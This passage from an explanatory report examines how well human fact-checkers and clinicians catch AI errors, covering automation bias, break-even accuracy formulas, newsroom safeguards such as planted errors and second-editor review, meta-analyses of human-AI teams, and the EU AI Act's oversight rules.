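| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 71% | 86% | 34% |
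| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict and steps | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Judged each step, then saw the AI's verdict and steps | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Judged each step and rated every document, then saw both | 62% | 74% | 32% |

He et al. conclude that working in steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but their averages give little support for this. On the three claims that the AI got wrong, people who judged each step did no better on average than people who used the simplest method. They did much better on a false claim about a moth (26% against 9%) but much worse on a true one about the Orient Express company (15% against 33%). On the claims that the AI got right, they scored about six points lower.

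Judging each of the AI's steps seemed to offset part of the harm of seeing them. When people's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, those who only saw the steps kept their own answer 47% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged each step and 73% for those who saw no steps. Even the last group gave up a correct answer in about a quarter of these cases, although they had committed to it beforehand.

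Working in steps also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Participants judged about 73% of individual steps correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would have got all three steps right only 39% of the time (0.73³). Asking them to rate every document was meant to make them read more carefully, but it made the task more mentally demanding and frustrating, and they became less accurate.

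People who judged the steps more accurately also got more of the final verdicts right (70%, compared with 58% for the others). He and colleagues take this as evidence that careful work on the steps makes the method effective. These people could also simply be better at checking claims, whether small or large.

The researchers chose claims that the AI had split correctly, but a newsroom can't count on correct splits. Software might split "The ward closed because it had no doctors" into "The ward closed" and "The ward had no doctors". Both steps could be true and the original claim false, since the split drops the word "because". A fact-checker should compare the steps with the original claim before checking any of them.

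### Editing the model's reasoning

If a fact-checker finds a mistake in an AI's reasoning, she can usually only send another message and hope the model takes it into account. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lets her change the reasoning itself. The system retrieves evidence, and a reasoning model writes out its working before giving a verdict. She reads the working and explains in ordinary language what is wrong. A second model turns her comments into edits that delete a step, correct it or add guidance. The reasoning model then continues from the edited text and produces a new verdict.

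Suppose the model has written "The hospital had no doctors, so the ward closed". In a normal chat, this sentence stays in the text that the model draws on, even after the fact-checker corrects it, whereas Co-FactChecker can remove it. Sahnan and colleagues prove mathematically that editing can produce less error than conversation, but the proof assumes that a mistake left in the text always does some harm, however good the correction. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm it does.

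A test of the system used 987 claims from four fact-checking websites, with a language model standing in for the fact-checker. On a scale from 0 to 1 for choosing the right label, the model scored 0.17 on its own, 0.24 after a conversation and 0.28 after editing. The difference between editing and conversation could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.12. Editing's advantage also tended to shrink with larger models, which may be better at following corrections in a conversation.

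The simulated fact-checker could read the published fact-check, so it already had the right answer and could not over-rely on the AI. The results therefore apply to someone who has noticed a mistake and wants to correct it, not to someone who believes the wrong verdict and so sees nothing to edit.

Two fact-checkers and three researchers also tried the system and generally preferred it to conversation. They rated the usefulness of working with AI this way at 3.3 out of 5. One complaint was that the model didn't allow for "a world outside the retrieved evidence" and so speculated about missing details. The system could not search for more evidence in response to feedback. In another case, it misinterpreted a comment, made the wrong edits, and was hard to correct.

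Letting fact-checkers edit a model's reasoning could also make an editor's job harder. The edited reasoning is tidier than a long conversation, but an editor who sees only the final version can't tell which steps the model got wrong or which ones the fact-checker changed. A newsroom that used such a system should keep every version.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Even a little extra work can discourage people from rejecting a wrong suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the correct one. The researchers measured performance on seven tables, four of which came with a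 wrong suggestion.

People who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but also more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher as a result, at 68% against 66%. That advantage disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other differences between participants. Beck and colleagues call the tendency to avoid the extra work weak, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of a large effect.

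Many interfaces let users accept a suggestion with one click but ask them to fill in a form if they reject it. The form may be intended to show why the tool fails, but it also gives users a reason to accept. In fact-checking, the work that follows a rejection can discourage it far more than the form does. A fact-checker who rejects a claim matcher's suggestion may have five hours of work ahead of her, whereas accepting it would finish the task.

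Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. On a fact-checking desk, one person could decide whether an earlier article fits the claim, and a colleague could write the new check if it doesn't. Another option is to make accepting and rejecting a suggestion take the same effort, for example by asking the user to paste in a source sentence that supports the choice. The experiment did not test either arrangement.

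Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the top 10% for accuracy made no clear difference, though the bonus may have been too small to matter. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, but more than half of the suggestions were wrong, and scepticism would be less of an advantage with a tool that is usually right.

### Rules for a newsroom

Some fact-checking organisations already have rules that could limit over-reliance, such as the editor's review in Central Europe, the Polish requirement that the whole team agree, and the Danish ban on using generative AI to gather evidence. These rules rest on professional judgement, since none of the experiments above compared desks with and without them.

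**Second-editor review.** A second person helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a fact-checker and her editor would each accept 60% of a tool's wrong verdicts. If their errors are unrelated, 36% of the wrong verdicts get past both (0.6 × 0.6). If the editor reads the verdict first and finds the same explanation convincing, the figure could be close to 60%. The editor could instead read the claim and the evidence and write down her own verdict before looking at the draft. This applies Buçinca's answer-first design to the editor and would take much less time than repeating the research.

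**Independent sourcing.** A desk could require at least one piece of evidence that the tool did not supply, such as confirmation by phone from the hospital. This would push fact-checkers to look for evidence that a search assistant can't retrieve. The rule has to specify what counts as independent, because a second chatbot may cite the same articles. None of the experiments above tested such a rule.

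A useful override log would record the tool's suggestion, the fact-checker's decision and, for a sample of claims, the right answer as later established by someone else. Without those answers, a fall in overrides could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking. If staff have to explain every override but never an acceptance, the log may discourage overrides, as extra work did in Beck's experiment. The desk could instead ask staff to explain a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

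**Planted errors.** An editor can insert wrong suggestions to see whether staff catch them, as long as she removes them before publication. Beck and colleagues propose a similar method for research, placing deliberately altered items throughout a task. A desk would need many planted errors to measure how often a fact-checker accepts them. If a fact-checker accepts 12 of 20, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. At one planted error a week, even that rough estimate would take almost five months.

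Planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. Beck's participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A desk that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate its staff's vigilance. In fact-checking, harder tests might include a genuine statistic with the wrong definition, or an accurate article about a slightly different claim.

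Staff probably also need to be told afterwards which suggestions were wrong. In Beck's experiment, some people first saw three wrong suggestions and others first saw three right ones, but both groups handled the later suggestions almost identically. Participants seem to have received no feedback on the first three, so some may not have noticed the errors.

**Simulation training.** The deepfake role-play seems well suited to training journalists to use detectors, though its designers did not compare trained and untrained journalists. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. A warning alone may not be enough, since Skitka's participants knew the monitor could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A simulation should include many cases in which the tool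 is right, or people may learn to reject whatever it suggests.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A safeguard can reduce over-reliance by helping people recognise wrong suggestions or by making them distrust all suggestions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people looked for themes in texts with different kinds of AI help. It uses two measures that can separate better recognition from general distrust. Sensitivity (d′) is how well people tell two kinds of item apart, and the criterion (c) is how readily they give a particular answer.

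To apply these measures to a fact-checker, let H be the share of wrong suggestions she rejects and F the share of right suggestions she rejects. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, where 50% becomes 0 and higher shares become positive. Then d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]. A lower c means she rejects suggestions more readily.

The fact-checker in the earlier example rejected 8 of 20 wrong suggestions and 4 of 80 right ones. The table compares her results with two invented outcomes after a new safeguard is introduced.

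| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| More suspicion | 60% | 13% | 1.38 | 0.44 |
| Better judgement | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

Both outcomes reduce over-reliance from 60% to 40%, so they would look the same in a study that reported only that figure. But suppose the tool makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. A more suspicious fact-checker catches ten more wrong suggestions but also rejects another 76 right ones. If each needless rejection adds an hour of work, the desk spends 76 hours to prevent ten errors. That may be worthwhile for accusations of a crime, but probably not for routine claims about minor statistics.

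Deadlines make this choice harder. In the earlier example, a tool saved an average of 44 minutes on an hour's search. A safeguard that adds ten minutes keeps most of that saving, but one that adds 45 minutes eliminates it. Staff who are short of time will be tempted to skip a slow safeguard or do it carelessly, and they are likely to be busiest during breaking news, when unreliable material spreads fastest.

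A fact-checking desk can decide in advance which claims need slower checks. It might let staff accept a translation of a background article after a quick look, but require an independent source before they publish a verdict that could ruin someone's reputation. If that source, such as a hospital, doesn't answer before the deadline, the desk can report that the claim is unverified and keep calling.

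## When does a human check make an AI-assisted verdict more accurate?

A human check makes verdicts more accurate only if the checker corrects more errors than she introduces by overriding the tool's right answers. This gets harder as tools improve, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly override. In most experiments, people working with AI have done better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

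### The break-even point

Suppose a tool labels claims true or false and gets a share p of them right. A fact-checker reviews every label, catching a share c of the tool's errors and wrongly overriding a share f of its correct labels. Her over-reliance is then 100% minus c, and her under-reliance is f.

The right labels she keeps make up p(1 − f) of all verdicts. The errors she catches add (1 − p)c, because with only two labels, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Joint accuracy is therefore p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

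The tool alone has accuracy p. Her check changes that by (1 − p)c − pf, so it helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf. This is true when p is below c / (c + f).

The fact-checker who reviewed 100 suggestions in the earlier example caught 40% of the wrong ones and overrode 5% of the right ones. Her break-even point is 0.4 / 0.45, or about 89%.

| Tool alone | Tool with her check | Change in percentage points |
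|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | +4 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 95% | 92.25% | −2.75 |
| 99% | 94.45% | −4.55 |

Her skill is the same in every row. But the 99%-accurate tool makes only ten errors in 1,000 labels. She catches four of them and overrides about 50 correct labels.

A safeguard can raise or lower the break-even point, which is the tool accuracy above which a fact-checker's review adds more errors than it removes. If better judgement lets her catch 60% of the tool's errors while still overriding 5% of its correct labels, the break-even point rises to 92%. If she catches 60% only because she is more suspicious, and so overrides 13% of correct labels, it falls to 82%.

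When there are more than two possible verdicts, a fact-checker who rejects an incorrect "false" may replace it with another incorrect verdict, such as "misleading". So c should include only the errors that she replaces with the right verdict.

### When errors become rare

The table assumes that c and f stay the same as the tool improves, which is unlikely. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and a long run of correct verdicts gives people less reason to look for them, so c would probably fall.

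Her skills may decline too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 experts review research on advanced AI, cites a study of clinicians who began using AI to detect tumours. Three months later, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%.

But growing trust can also lower f. Suppose the fact-checker trusts a 90% accurate tool so much that she catches only 20% of its errors but overrides only 1% of its right labels. Joint accuracy rises from 89.5% to 91.1% even though her over-reliance rises from 60% to 80%, so a manager who measured only over-reliance would wrongly think her work had got worse.

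Few experiments have tested what happens when errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists used an AI system that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 observations, they lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction. Reassuringly, the rare errors did not mislead them very often. But the 12 do not include mistakes that the pathologists would have made without AI, so they don't give the value of c. A trial also can't show how closely pathologists would check the system after using it for years.

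### What average accuracy leaves out

The formula counts every mistake equally. In 1,000 labels from a 90% tool, the fact-checker in the first example catches 40 errors and creates 45. If the 40 would have been false accusations of lying and the 45 are lies she lets pass, most editors would probably consider the check worthwhile. To account for this, a desk can multiply each side of the condition by the harm one such mistake does. If a false accusation is ten times as harmful as a missed lie, the check prevents 400 units of harm and causes 45.

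Average accuracy also doesn't measure accountability. Somebody has to explain a verdict to the politician it criticises, correct it if it is wrong, and perhaps defend it in court. A news organisation may reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to have an editor who can do this. But an editor who approves verdicts without reading the evidence can't explain them, so her approval shows who is responsible without making the verdict better supported.

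### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people performed alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

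The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as a true-or-false verdict does.

Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people were better at the task (0.46), but worse results than AI alone when AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

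| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's accuracy (p) was 73% in both tasks, so the opposite results must come from how often people corrected its errors (c) and how often they overrode its right answers (f). To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people had to be right about at least 63% of the birds that the AI got wrong (17 / 27). With the hotel reviews, they must have overridden at least 5% of the AI's right answers (4 / 73), and more if they caught any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

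The overall loss may depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee AI, reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). But in the 171 results that included AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

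Comparing the combination of person and tool with "the better of the two" is also a demanding test. The analysis picks the better one after seeing the results, whereas a newsroom has to choose beforehand. If luck raised the better one's score, the combination will look worse than it should.

In fact-checking experiments, human checks have both raised and lowered accuracy. In Si and colleagues' study, people who read ChatGPT's one-sided explanations were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT itself. In Schmitt and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who saw the AI's ratings were more accurate than both the ratings and their own first answers, but the researchers had made the wrong ratings easy to spot.

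### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical studies make it possible to estimate c and f for trained professionals. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received deliberately wrong suggestions, and *Augmentation or erosion?* also gives the results for moderately experienced readers. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports how clinicians did with an AI system for diagnosing autism. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could change their answers. Unlike the wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study, this system's mistakes were not planted.

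The last column below uses c / (c + f), and the figures for Chanda's physicians come from the paper's counts.

| Reviewers | Right when AI was right (1 − f) | Right when AI was wrong (c) | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
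| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% | 52% |
| Physicians answering skin questions | 89.6% | 33.7% | 76% |

These break-even points are rough, because the cases the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too. Still, in every row, the check would lower average accuracy if the tool were right 80% of the time.

In Chanda's study, physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with AI. But the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, about five points more than the physicians who used it. Over-reliance was only part of the reason. Of the physicians' 128 wrong final answers, 67 were in cases where the AI had been right. In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's.

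The AI's high score may not carry over to new patients, because the questions came from public datasets that the model might have seen in training. On open-ended questions about case reports published after its training, a version built on a Llama 4 model was right only 62% of the time. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but a tool with that accuracy would be below the physicians' break-even point, so their check might well help.

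Sources made the physicians more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. When physicians had the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but fact-checkers face the same danger when a real document appears to support a wrong verdict.

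AI can leave professionals less accurate than they were before seeing its output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes 560 assessments in which medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. After seeing the AI's estimate, they changed their answer 67 times, correcting 29 wrong judgements but abandoning 38 right ones, which left them with nine fewer right judgements overall. Time pressure did not make them abandon right judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

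Explanations don't necessarily prevent such errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

Some doctors make too little use of good AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology study in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

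### Who gives the advice

People also respond to the name attached to advice. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, showed 87 students at the University of Osaka 30 Japanese news articles written by people, by GPT-2 (an early language model), or partly by each. The students estimated how much of each article was human-written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and could then revise their own.

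Students moved 59% of the way towards ChatGPT's estimates on average, but 33% of the way towards another student's, although the two sources were almost equally accurate (72.1% and 71.9%). When the advice was poor, students were less likely to improve with ChatGPT's advice than with a fellow student's.

Even so, the ChatGPT group's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.4%, slightly above that of the advice itself. This was possible because the answers were numbers, so people could compromise. If a student's answer is 40, ChatGPT's is 80 and the truth is 60, the midpoint is right. A fact-checker who has to choose between "true" and "false" can't benefit in this way, because there is no midpoint.

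In further sessions in 2025, other students moved their estimates 55% of the way towards those of linguists and 51% of the way towards ChatGPT's. The linguists' estimates were somewhat less accurate than ChatGPT's (69.2%, against 72.2%), although, unlike the students, the linguists were not paid for accuracy. People may therefore defer to an impressive title as well as to a machine. The task was to detect AI-generated text, which is different from detecting falsehoods, since people write false articles too.

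### How accurate is AI fact-checking?

The value of p depends on the tool's task. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave language models 300 real claims, each with evidence that human annotators had gathered, mixed with passages about other claims. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

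The best single model was right about 186 claims, or 62%. Asking it five times and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196, or 65%. Giving every claim the same verdict would have scored 35%. A larger model from the same family got 156 right, mainly because it answered "not enough information" much more often.

These figures probably underestimate what the best current systems can do. The researchers used fairly small models, compressed them to run on one machine and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. They also included many claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, which are especially hard to judge. But the models did not have to find the evidence. In the team's earlier tests with retrieved web pages, the same small model was right about only 50 claims in one set of 100 and 39 in another.

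A human check is easy to justify when a tool is right 62% of the time. A fact-checker who catches 40% of the tool's errors makes the final verdicts more accurate as long as she overrides fewer than about a quarter of its correct verdicts (0.38 × 0.4 / 0.62 = 0.245).

The formula also applies when the checker is another AI. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which some models quoted evidence for or against a claim and another model audited the quotations. When the procedure reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the one an initial model had given. The procedure got 16 of the 114 claims right that the initial model had not, and overturned 7 of the initial model's 186 right verdicts, a net gain of nine. If those rates stayed the same, this check would stop helping once the initial model's accuracy reached about 79%.

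Models from different developers did not make independent errors. Two of the larger models, from different families, were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Comparing their answers would have exposed only nine of these errors.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

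Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness is a weak requirement on its own. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use. Its list includes certain uses in hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also qualify. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

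Ordinary fact-checking tools aren't on the list, so Article 14 generally won't apply to them. The list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a claim matcher that helps a journalist find an earlier article has a different purpose. A media detector could be high-risk if police use it to assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation, but it would not be if a newsroom used it.

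Article 50 of the Act also requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A fact-checking organisation could therefore publish an AI-written article without a label because an editor had reviewed it. If the editor hardly looked at it, readers would lose the warning and gain very little checking.

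### Can human review give false assurance?

The people who rely on a review step usually don't know how many errors it catches. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and its owner assumes that an editor catches 90% of them. The owner expects five errors to remain, but if the editor actually catches 10%, 45 remain. The owner may also have cancelled other checks because the editor seemed to make them unnecessary, and the editor gets the blame when an error is discovered. Adding the editor could then make the system less safe than openly using the tool without her.

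*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, takes this argument much further. It concludes from an experiment by Green and Chen that human reviewers are "cognitively incapable" of reliably correcting AI errors. The evidence does not support such a general claim. People in the bird experiment improved on the AI by 17 points, which they could not have done without recognising its errors.

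Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, calling human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications but warning that automation bias and the limited speed of human decisions restrict what it can achieve. Some systems also make too many decisions for people to review, and human error can add to the AI's errors. Automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Bengio and colleagues mention, but do not recommend, testing employees periodically or running "reliance drills" to detect over-reliance.

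The main reply to the critics is that an organisation can use such tests to measure c and f and then redesign the review. It might assign a person only the parts of a task that she does better than the tool. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, though the studies that did so may also have differed in other ways.

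An organisation can also choose which outputs people review. Suppose a tool correctly judges 98% of 900 simple claims and 70% of 100 difficult ones, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors and overrides 5% of its correct verdicts.

| Claims reviewed | Right verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 952 |
| All | about 924 |
| Only the 100 difficult ones | about 961 |

Reviewing a tenth of the claims is the best choice here, and reviewing all of them is the worst. But the organisation has to know in advance which claims are difficult.

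Telling reviewers how often a tool fails may help, but they can interpret the information in unexpected ways. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, told 400 people that a deepfake detector wrongly flagged either 3% or 30% of real images. Those told 30% were more likely to believe the detector when it called an image real. That makes sense if a detector that flags too many real images rarely misses a fake, but a high false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee this, so reviewers also need to know how often the detector misses fakes.

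The critics are right that having a review step is not evidence that it works. Their argument is much weaker against an organisation that regularly tests its reviewers with realistic errors and changes the process when they miss too many. An organisation that has never measured how often its reviewers catch errors has no basis for telling the public that human review makes its AI safe.

### Is fact-checking a good test of human oversight?

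In some ways, fact-checkers are close to ideal overseers. Their training makes them sceptical, they often have hours rather than seconds to reach a verdict, and they can look for evidence outside the tool. Because they publish their sources and corrections, outsiders can find some of the errors they miss. The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment were already more accurate than the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did best together in that situation.

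Corrections are an incomplete record, though, because politicians complain about an unfair "false" but not about an undeserved "true". Counting corrections would therefore overestimate c by an unknown amount.

Fact-checking also often has no certain right answer to judge accuracy against. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' study named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smallest model labelled the claim "supported", as the annotators had, while two larger models labelled it "not enough information". The larger models' answer is at least defensible, but it counted as an error because it differed from the annotators' label.

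Such disagreements matter more as tools improve. Suppose a tool and the human-written answer key are each right on 95% of true-or-false claims, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5% of claims, and in half of those cases the tool will be right and the key wrong (0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%). A fact-checker who correctly accepted the tool's verdict in those cases would appear to be over-relying on it. To measure c for a very accurate tool, researchers need claims whose answers are much more certain than this, such as claims about figures in an official table, but human judgement matters least for those claims.

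These advantages and problems affect how far results from fact-checkers would apply to other overseers. If fact-checkers with time and outside sources still accepted many clearly wrong verdicts, a clerk who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day would probably do worse. But if fact-checkers caught nearly all of them, that would be much weaker evidence that the clerk would too.
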